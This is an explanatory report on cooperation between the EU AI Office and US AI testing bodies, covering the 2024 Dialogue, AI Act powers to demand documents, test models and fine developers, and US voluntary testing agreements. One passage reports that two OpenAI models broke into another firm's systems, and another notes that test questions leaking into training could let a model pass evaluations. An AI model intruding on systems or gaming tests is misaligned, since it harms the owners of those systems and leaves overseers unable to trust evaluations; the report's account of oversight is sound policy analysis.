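# Cooperation between the EU AI Office and US AI safety bodies on the oversight of AI

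## The EU AI Office, the US centre and the 2024 agreement to link them

In April 2024 the European Union and the United States agreed to link the EU AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, two new public bodies that deal with advanced artificial intelligence. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that other firms build into their own products. It enforces the EU's AI Act against the companies that make these models. The AI Safety Institute, part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models and helps to write voluntary standards, but it cannot compel a company to do anything. Most of the leading developers are American and sell in Europe, so the AI Office has an obvious interest in what American testers know.

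### What ministers agreed in Leuven

The agreement came out of the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum in which EU commissioners and US cabinet members had met since 2021. Its sixth meeting took place in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis, executive vice-presidents of the Commission, co-chaired it with US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai. Most of their announcements concerned other matters, such as computer chips, 6G and green public procurement.

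According to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the leaders of the EU AI Office and the US centre had briefed one another on their approaches and mandates, and the two bodies now "committed to establishing a Dialogue". It was mainly meant "to foster scientific information exchange" between their scientific staff and affiliates on topics such as benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks for comparing models), potential risks, and future trends in the technology. Ministers added that the work would help to carry out an earlier joint roadmap on evaluation, and so limit divergence between the two systems of AI governance.

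The ministers' commitment on the AI Office and the AI Safety Institute takes up one paragraph of the White House text. They set no timetable for the Dialogue, asked for no joint document, and wrote nothing about investigations, companies' confidential papers or access to models. They were more specific elsewhere in the text. They planned to extend two "administrative arrangements" on semiconductors for three years, one for early warning of supply disruptions and one under which each side tells the other about its public support for chipmakers. Another arrangement, between the US National Science Foundation and the Commission's digital department, covered research on 6G. Science agencies on both sides also had an arrangement on AI research for the public good, with joint working groups on extreme weather and energy.

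Expectations had been higher before the meeting. Three weeks earlier, citing a document they had seen, Brandstätter and Comte (2024) reported in *EU, US artificial intelligence agencies to collaborate on generative AI framework* that Brussels and Washington planned to announce a cooperation agreement between the two bodies. Shortly before the meeting, a Commission official went further, telling TechCrunch that the cooperation was meant to strengthen the use of regulatory powers over AI. (The exact wording is uncertain because the remark comes from a reposted copy of TechCrunch's report, *EU and US set to announce joint working on AI safety, standards*.) After the meeting, leaders presented the result as joint work on tools to evaluate AI models, according to Science|Business' *EU and US to work together on AI guidelines*.

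Where the unnamed official's briefing and the agreed text differ, the text is the better guide to what each side undertook. Ministers wrote nothing about enforcement into the passage that created the Dialogue, and the American institute had no regulatory powers to strengthen. The official's remark can still be reconciled with the text. A regulator that has to judge whether a model is dangerous needs good tests, and the best testers may work in another government. Scientific exchange could therefore strengthen enforcement indirectly, by making the enforcer better informed, and the European side could reasonably have hoped for this.

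The 2024 agreement was a political commitment with no legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024) noted that Congress had no formal role in approving what the TTC produced, and suggested that Congress might ask whether this limits how durable and enforceable the results are.

### The two bodies

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, as the AI Act neared adoption. The office was to supervise the makers of general-purpose models, on whom the Act places duties, across the whole Union. It is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, DG Connect, rather than an independent agency, so its staff answer to the same institution that negotiates trade with the United States. It barely existed as an organisation at the time of the Leuven meeting. The Commission unveiled it only at the end of May, when Vestager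 said it would "evaluate and test general purpose AI" together with developers and scientists (Taipei Times, 2024). The European Commission also tasks it with supporting the national authorities that apply the rest of the Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents from developers, commission evaluations and impose fines, as Christoph (2026) explained shortly before that date in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

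The US centre is slightly older and has changed more. The Biden administration announced it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after the president signed an executive order on AI. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. The institute's mission was to help define and advance the science of AI safety. NIST has never regulated AI companies, and the institute worked with developers by agreement from the start.

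President Trump's second administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but removed "safety" from its name. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* traces the shift in policy through the first half of 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told leaders in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In March, NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. The U.S. Department of Commerce then renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* dates the change to 3 June.

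The centre was renamed a second time in the autumn of 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The exact day of the change is unclear, but NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a general topic page last revised on 30 September 2026, already uses the new term. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. Its job is to coordinate federal policy on AI.

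By then the centre had also lost its director, Chris Fall, who resigned in July 2026 after three months in the post, leaving it without permanent leadership (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). This is a practical problem for European officials as much as a political one, because it is hard to maintain a working relationship with an office whose leadership keeps changing.

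The US centre's work has changed less than its changes of name would suggest. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a body that still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for skills that could threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. In the summer of 2026 the centre finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, an openly released model from the Chinese company Z.ai. European regulators worry about the same risks, so the two sides still share the scientific subject matter on which the 2024 Dialogue was based.

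The centre's current tasks include representing American interests abroad and working to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is harder to reconcile with the Dialogue than its other tasks. NIST does not name any government, but the AI Act is the most prominent foreign law that binds American developers of general-purpose models. An official of the centre who helped the AI Office build a case against an American company could be working against the centre's own instructions, which leaves very little room for help with enforcement. Help with test methods is easier to defend, because good tests may spare companies from bad ones and because the centre is also told to secure American dominance of international standards.

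### The Washington meeting and what followed

The Dialogue did begin. On 11 July 2024 Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, and Roberto Viola, the head of DG Connect, opened a first session at the Department of Commerce in Washington. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the AI Safety Institute, and Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, led the technical discussion. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* gives three main topics:

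- watermarking and the authentication of synthetic content, that is, ways to mark text, images or sound made by AI so that people or software can recognise them later;
- government computing infrastructure;
- AI for societal good, in this case weather models that help to forecast environmental disasters.

The list is a little surprising, because the ministers at Leuven had mentioned benchmarks and potential risks. The officials discussed "key risks" in general, but none of their three main topics was testing powerful models for dangerous abilities, which was the reason for having an AI Safety Institute. One topic, weather forecasting, is unrelated to supervising AI companies. Watermarking was the closest to the AI Office's legal work, because the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content.

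The US experts at the meeting came from the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the weather and ocean agency NOAA and the State Department. The European experts came from the Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Academics and civil society groups joined the session on watermarking. NIST named no participating agency responsible for investigating companies. A meeting of scientists and diplomats may have been a sensible start, because two governments can discuss watermarking and weather freely without touching on any company's secrets.

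The two bodies said they were both interested in exploring good practice and tools for watermarking, promoting those tools in their own work, and holding further technical exchanges about the risks of synthetic content. They also repeated an ambition from the AI summit in Seoul that May to build an international network of government bodies working on the science of AI safety. They announced no date for a second session.

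In November 2024 the AI Office attended the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, where synthetic content was again on the agenda, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). The Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the office as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise published in July 2025. These meetings and tests among many governments brought European and American officials together, but they did not continue the bilateral Dialogue.

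There is no known public record of a second session of the Dialogue, either from the last months of the Biden administration or from the period after January 2025. Officials may have met or phoned each other without announcing it. But both sides publicised the first session, and a regular series of meetings would probably have left some public record.

The TTC also seems to have ended without any formal closure. Its future was in doubt even before the Dialogue existed. A week before the Leuven meeting, Euronews' *EU, US to announce 6G vision, cooperation on AI at TTC summit* (2024) predicted that it would probably be the last, because the forum might not survive the elections on both sides of the Atlantic. Blinken had called Leuven the "capstone" meeting. Ministers planned to spend the rest of 2024 consulting interested parties on the TTC's future, and in November the Congressional Research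 Service still found it unclear whether the next administration would want to continue it.

On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Future of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC)* (2025) set out three scenarios for the forum. By March, the Polish Institute of International Affairs expected the TTC to matter less than before (*Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, 2025). There is no known public record of a seventh ministerial meeting. The lack of further meetings hurt the AI Dialogue, which had begun as an item on the TTC's agenda with no legal basis or budget line of its own. After Leuven, no ministerial meeting was scheduled at which anyone would have to report on the Dialogue's progress.

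European leaders have since asked for closer cooperation more than once. In June 2026, after US authorities had made the developer Anthropic block access to its newest models on national security grounds, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told G7 leaders that Europe and the US should be "strong partners in AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*). In September, at a G20 meeting where American officials were urging other countries to avoid the European approach, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, argued that the two sides often end up addressing the same safety concerns (Axios, *EU tech chief*, 2026). Soon afterwards she called for national AI safety bodies to work together more closely, while acknowledging Washington's opposition to international regulation (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). These appeals are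 evidence that the EU wants a working channel, and perhaps also that the existing one achieves little.

### Four kinds of cooperation

Part of the confusion about what Leuven achieved comes from the word "cooperation", which covers activities with very different legal requirements. For example, suppose the US centre tests an American company's model before release and finds that it can break into a power plant's control systems.

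The simplest way for the US centre to cooperate with the AI Office is to talk to it. For example, the centre's head could tell the AI Office's director that the newest models are getting better at attacking industrial systems and that Europeans should watch for this. Such a conversation needs almost no legal basis, but officials must have their superiors' permission and keep companies' secrets out of it.

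The centre could also share its method (the tasks, software and scoring rules) so that the AI Office can run the same test itself. The centre must have the legal right to pass the material on, and both sides must agree to store it safely, since a leaked test of this kind could help attackers and would be useless once developers had trained their models on it. An administrative arrangement like those on semiconductors would probably be enough, because no company's confidential information is shared.

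Sharing evidence is a bigger step, because the centre would hand over the test result itself, with the company's name, the model version and the test logs. The company may have given the centre access on the understanding that the findings would stay with the US government. The AI Office has the same difficulty in the other direction, because it must keep confidential the documents it obtains from companies under the AI Act. So either the company has to consent, or the two authorities need a confidentiality arrangement that lets one give the other protected business information and complies with the secrecy laws on both sides.

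Acting together is the most demanding form of cooperation. The two authorities might open parallel inquiries into the model, coordinate the timing of their document requests and press for a single remedy. One might ask the other to act on its behalf, or hold back out of regard for the other's interests, a practice that lawyers call comity. Or they might agree to accept each other's tests instead of repeating them, which is mutual recognition. Joint enforcement requires each authority to have its own domestic powers, which two executives cannot create by signing a statement. The AI Office has these powers but the US centre does not, so the AI Office would need a different American partner for a joint investigation.

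*Looking ahead* (2025), a University of Oxford paper on the AI Office and its British counterpart, uses a different scale, with four levels of engagement based on how closely the bodies work together. In recruitment, for instance, they might compete for staff, tell each other what skills they need, coordinate their plans, or pay jointly for training. The scale is useful for deciding how much effort to invest, but legal difficulty does not rise with effort. Sending one test report across the Atlantic takes a minute but may be unlawful, while a joint training fund costs money and takes years but raises few questions of secrecy.

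Legally, the 2024 Dialogue belongs to the first kind. The Leuven text comes close to the sharing of methods when it mentions benchmarks, but it only made them a topic for discussion and did not oblige anyone to share one. If the Commission official who hoped for stronger regulatory powers meant more than better-informed regulators, that would have required sharing evidence or acting jointly, and ministers provided for neither. In the example of the power plant, the AI Office might have learned from the Dialogue that models of this kind deserved a closer look. It would still have had to obtain the model, test it and gather its own evidence before it could order the company to change anything.

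## What each body can require of AI developers

The AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents, give access to a model for testing, make the model safer or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine. The US centre has none of these powers and can test models only with the developers' agreement.

The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) describes the AI Office as the sole authority for enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. An American developer therefore deals with one investigator for the whole EU on these rules. The Act gives some powers to "the Commission" and others to "the AI Office", but the office is part of the Commission, so the distinction mostly affects who signs a decision. The office's staff examine the model, and the Commission adopts formal decisions such as fines.

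Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported. The same duties had applied to developers since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. For models that were on the market before August 2025, full enforcement begins in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Developers replace their leading models so often that this delay mainly protects older products.

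### Requests for information

An inquiry would normally start with a request for documents. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to ask for the documentation that a developer already has to keep under the Act, and for any additional information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The documentation describes how the developer built and tested the model. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as models "with systemic risk", it also covers how the developer assessed and reduced serious dangers. The Commission does not have to suspect an infringement before it asks.

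The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also prompt a request for information if it explains why it needs the information for its tasks.

Developers are protected mainly by the rules on what a request must contain. The Commission has to state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, so that the company can explain itself before a formal deadline starts to run, but the developer cannot insist on one.

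People outside the AI Office can report concerns through three channels that the Commission has set up, which Gao (2026) lists in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai: a complaints tool open to anyone, a separate route for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with a developer. The article also reports criticism from Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the Parliament. He said that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into another firm's systems in July, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

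### Testing the model

The AI Office could test a model itself if the developer's documents leave the main question open. For example, the documents for the American model that can break into a power plant's control systems might show that the company had tested it against office networks but never against industrial equipment.

Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and it needs one of two grounds in the European Commission's *Article 92*. It may evaluate any general-purpose model if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate Union-level dangers, in particular after the scientific panel has sent it a formal warning called a "qualified alert". The office can investigate systemic risk without waiting for a request for documents to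 fail, so in the power plant case it could start by evaluating the model if it thought the danger serious enough.

The Act mentions access through APIs (interfaces through which other software sends a model requests and receives its answers) and through other technical means, including source code. Much of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under these rules the Commission can ask for:

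- the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine how it behaves;
- the computing infrastructure on which the developer runs the model;
- the ability to inspect and alter the state of the system while testers interact with it;
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The developer must remove technical limits that would materially impede the test. The Commission can also require it to turn off any logging of the testers' activity, because a developer that could read the test questions could train its next model to pass the test.

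These powers are strong on paper, but the Commission must give its reasons for wanting access, specify the technical means and the time limit, and ask only for access appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. For example, checking whether a model marks synthetic images would hardly justify demanding its weights.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It normally chooses them through an open call or from a standing list, though it may appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer during at least the previous twelve months. Article 78 of the Act requires experts to keep what they see confidential. The developer can object in writing that an expert is unsuitable, and the Commission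 may end an appointment if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence.

### Changes, restrictions and withdrawal

If the AI Office finds a problem, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer for three kinds of measure, each of which must be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its basic duties, such as keeping documentation or, for a company from outside the EU, appointing a representative there. It can ask for measures to reduce systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

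The Act calls these demands "requests", but a developer that ignores one can face a fine. The Commission must evaluate a model before demanding safeguards against systemic risk, but the Act doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission demands a model's withdrawal, even though that is the harsher measure. A company facing withdrawal without an evaluation would presumably argue that the Commission had not shown it to be necessary.

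During a structured dialogue, the developer of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments to reduce the danger. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare the matter closed. In the power plant example, the company might promise to block requests about industrial control systems and to let outside testers check the block. The company would avoid a fine, and the Commission would get working safeguards without years in court. If the company broke its promise, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed.

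Under the procedural rules of July 2026, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It may do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that at first sight points to an infringement. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, so a developer might well dispute whether the Commission could create this power in an implementing regulation. No court has yet ruled on this.

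*Article 94*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also gives developers of general-purpose models the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020. Under that law, an authority must state the grounds for a decision, tell the company how to challenge it and, unless the matter is too urgent, hear the company first.

### Fines

The Commission can use all the powers described so far without opening formal proceedings. It opens these only with a view to a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four kinds of conduct for which it may fine a developer that acted intentionally or negligently:

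- breaking the relevant rules of the Act;
- failing to answer a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine for each of them is 3% of the developer's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum sets the limit for companies with a turnover below €500 million, and the percentage sets it for larger ones. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could have to pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, while a developer with a turnover of €300 billion could have to pay up to €9 billion. Turnover includes sales outside Europe and sales of products unrelated to AI.

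These are upper limits, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the developer has made. But because the ceiling is uniform, a developer that fears the result of a test cannot reduce its maximum fine by refusing the test.

The developer's rights are most extensive at this stage. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can also ask to see the file. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. A small number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually read the documents on the file in full, under confidentiality terms that bar them from sharing the contents with the developer. Any American test report that the Commission cited in its findings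 would reach the developer in the same way, and the US centre would have to consider this before sending one.

A developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each investigative step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the matter spends in court.

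### The AI Office's staff

The unit that would evaluate the most advanced models sold in the EU, a market of some 450 million people, had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Commissioner Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure in a reply to a member of the Parliament, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She said the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The two counts may come from different dates or treat vacancies and contractors differently.

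A second unit deals with regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units employ 71 people and expect to add about 40 posts in 2027, for a total of about 111. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The planned posts would close a little under half of the gap between current staffing and that figure.

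Funding posts may not be enough, either. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that, at an earlier point, the office had just over 125 staff and had not found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. It had had more success hiring researchers, including one from Google and one from the British government's AI Security Institute. Uuk reported that criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement continued into October 2026.

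The AI Office can appoint outside experts, which partly eases its shortage of specialist staff. For example, it can test whether a model could help someone attack a power plant without employing its own specialist in industrial control systems. But its staff still have to choose the experts, set the questions and defend the findings against lawyers for some of the world's richest companies.

### The US centre's agreements with developers

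Five American developers have announced testing agreements with the US centre. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in August 2024, and the centre has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Meta appears in neither announcement.

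The agreements let the centre test models before release, assess them afterwards and do research with the developers. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the public had not seen. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, which make a model's abilities easier to measure. A model with full safeguards will usually refuse to help with an attack, and the refusal reveals little about whether it could have helped.

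Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the centre convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so people with secret knowledge of how to attack a power plant or build a biological weapon can help test the model. A European regulator would find this hard to match.

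The centre cannot require developers to take a test or act on its findings. NIST described the agreements as a way of encouraging "voluntary product improvements" and mentioned no penalty for a company that declines a test or disregards a finding. The administration has kept to this approach. Stanciuc describes an executive order that asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review rather than making testing mandatory.

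When the centre was renamed in June 2025, the Commerce Department instructed it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That instruction gives the centre a further reason to withhold any test result that could lead to a European fine.

### Money, leadership and the White House

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired that person within days. Chris Fall then held the post for three months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

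The centre has also stopped publishing its research. By August members of Congress were asking why it no longer released its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. This may be the most damaging of the changes for the AI Office. Its staff could read published reports without a treaty, a confidentiality arrangement or a company's consent, and the scientific panel could use them in deciding whether to send a qualified alert.

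The centre's links to the White House have grown closer. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

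Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. But both describe the same direction of change, and the word "informally" suggests that the centre is still legally part of the Commerce Department.

Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Other observers think closeness to the president could give a small office more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more funds and support.

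The critics' worry seems better supported so far. The reports stopped while Kratsios and Cairncross were apparently already helping to manage the centre, although nobody has shown that they caused this. The extra money is still only a hope, and Congress would have to provide it. But the optimists have a point that an office advising the people who decide American AI policy could get a European request answered where an obscure unit of a standards agency might not. However, its closeness to those people would also make it easier for the White House to forbid an answer.

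The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it is not independent of politics either. But a developer it fines can see the findings, reply to them and challenge the fine in court. Nobody outside the US government has a comparable way to check whether an unpublished US test report is complete.

### The voluntary pact and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 the White House added a second voluntary arrangement, independent of the centre's agreements. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies had signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump presented it on 29 September. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he signed the order on the term "Super Intelligence" the same day.

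The companies promise to keep controls that make their technology behave as intended, and to correct problems promptly. They also agree to work with external auditors, who check, among other things, that models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for a company that breaks what Trump called a "morally binding" agreement. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump spoke of a board to oversee safety but did not say who would sit on it.

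The pact and the AI Act both expect developers to control dangerous behaviour and let outsiders examine their models, but they differ in who is in charge of the examination. Under the Act, the Commission selects the expert and reviews the expert's contracts with developers, while a company under the pact apparently hires its own auditor. Vice President JD Vance praised this preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. By November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies keep their promises.

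The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced five days later, has the task of carrying out the pact. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton may also allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Companies would use this organisation to write rules for their own industry and check that members follow them.

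All this makes it harder for the AI Office to know whom to talk to. In July 2024 its director met the director of the US institute. A European official with the same questions today might need to talk to the centre's acting head about test methods, Kratsios or Cairncross about permission, and Clayton about anything involving the pact. If industry does set up its own organisation, some of the most useful information may be held by a private body that no government-to-government agreement would bind.

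### Legal powers on one side, expertise on the other

In theory, the two bodies complement each other well. The AI Office can enforce the law, but it has a small staff and only a few months of experience as an enforcer. The US centre has no legal power over developers, but it has completed dozens of evaluations, has colleagues with access to classified knowledge, and works with companies that show it models before release.

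Neither body can easily share its access to AI developers with the other. The Commission may demand documents and access only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it could not question a developer solely because US officials wanted information. This limits what the US centre can gain from cooperation, since the Act also covers companies that have no testing agreement with the centre, including Chinese developers that sell in Europe. The AI Office might one day hold documents about a Chinese model that American testers have had to study without the developer's cooperation, but it would still need a lawful way to share them.

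By contrast, the US centre depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. A developer that expected its test results to reach the AI Office could legally decline the next test or offer a version of the model with its safeguards in place. The US centre would then know less, and so would anyone it shared its findings with. Its agreements with developers would also count against its staff if the Commission considered them as independent experts under Article 92.

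For this reason, the US centre could more realistically share its knowledge of how to test than its results. If it gave the AI Office a good set of tasks for measuring attacks on industrial control systems, the AI Office could use its own powers to obtain the power plant model, run the tasks and defend the result as its own evidence. The developer would have no new reason to distrust the US centre, which would not have shared anything the developer had told it in confidence.

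## Common definitions, test methods and joint tests

Sharing a test method helps only if both bodies interpret its results the same way. Suppose the US centre finds that a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks. The AI Office can use this figure if it knows what counts as completing a task, how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use. The two bodies do not have to agree on what to do next. The US centre might suggest improvements to the developer, while the AI Office might ask whether the developer had assessed and reduced the risk as the AI Act requires.

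Common measurement therefore suits two authorities that apply different laws, because each can accept the other's facts and still reach its own legal conclusion. But the AI Act sets no success rate at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell, so the AI Office would still have to argue that the 40% rate shows a breach of a particular duty.

### The Joint Roadmap

The EU and the United States planned their common measurement about a year before either body existed, in the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). They acknowledged that they might disagree about who should assess risks and about the balance between binding rules and voluntary measures. But they thought both systems needed the same scientific groundwork, and they planned three expert groups to provide it:

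- one on terminology;
- one on technical standards and on tools for managing risk;
- one on monitoring and measuring the risks of AI.

The groups were to build a public online hub of metrics and test methods, and a tracker of existing and emerging risks that drew on reports of real incidents. They were also to develop "interoperable" tests, whose results both sides could use. The two governments expected such tests to help with research and consumer choice, and noted that authorities could use them to check compliance with rules. They also noted that a tester can learn little about a system's safety from its accuracy without knowing where people will use it and how an error would harm them.

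Including a metric in the hub would not "constrain or prejudge" what the EU or the US did as a regulator. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023) summarises a public meeting where officials from DG Connect and NIST repeated that both sides would keep full autonomy. The officials also said that the TTC would not write standards itself and that the hub was a longer-term project.

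Only the work on terminology is known to have led to a finished joint product. Ministers praised the Roadmap's progress at their meeting in January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Report on TTC's Trustworthy AI and Risk Management Roadmap*, but there is no known public record that the joint hub or the joint risk tracker ever went online. NIST runs its own catalogue of metrics and methods, organised around its voluntary framework for managing risk. Jeanmaire (2023) warned in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance* that the TTC's non-binding nature would limit its impact, and the outcome fits her warning. A hub needs continuing staff and money, whereas a group of experts can finish a list of terms in a few months.

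### The shared list of terms

The expert group published its first list of terms in 2023 and collected comments on it from outside experts that autumn. Ministers released the second edition at Leuven in April 2024. It added 13 terms and revised 24, as reported in Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance*. The new terms included "AI system", "prompt", "training data" and "data leakage", and the revised ones included basic terms such as "model" and "trustworthy AI".

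Such a list can prevent misunderstandings. For example, some engineers use "data leakage" to mean the escape of private information, while others use it to mean that test questions have ended up in a model's training data. A European official who read in an American report that a test "suffered from leakage" would need to know which of these had happened.

However, a shared glossary cannot remove differences written into each side's rules. *Global AI Governance*, by Tréhu and Jorge Ricart, compares the AI Act with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump has since revoked. The order called for guidelines on "dual-use" models, while the Act regulates "general-purpose" models and adds requirements for those with high-risk capabilities. The American term classifies models by the harm they could do, and the European term by the range of tasks they can perform. A versatile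 but weak model would therefore fall under the Act but probably outside the American category. This difference matters little for test scores, which do not depend on a model's legal category, but it matters more when one side reads the other's conclusions. An American finding that a model was not "dual-use", for instance, would not have released its developer from any European duty.

### The pilot of November 2024

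Practical work on testing moved to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The European Commission hoped that the network's members would "eventually reach a state of complementary testing", which presumably meant dividing up the work and relying on one another's results. The AI Office and Britain also coordinated a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, in which reproducibility was one of six requirements.

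Three members had already held a rehearsal. In October and November the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model made by Meta, and their experts met weekly to compare results. They used three public benchmarks:

- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems;
- SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer, to catch a model that makes things up;
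- MMMLU, a test of performance in fourteen languages.

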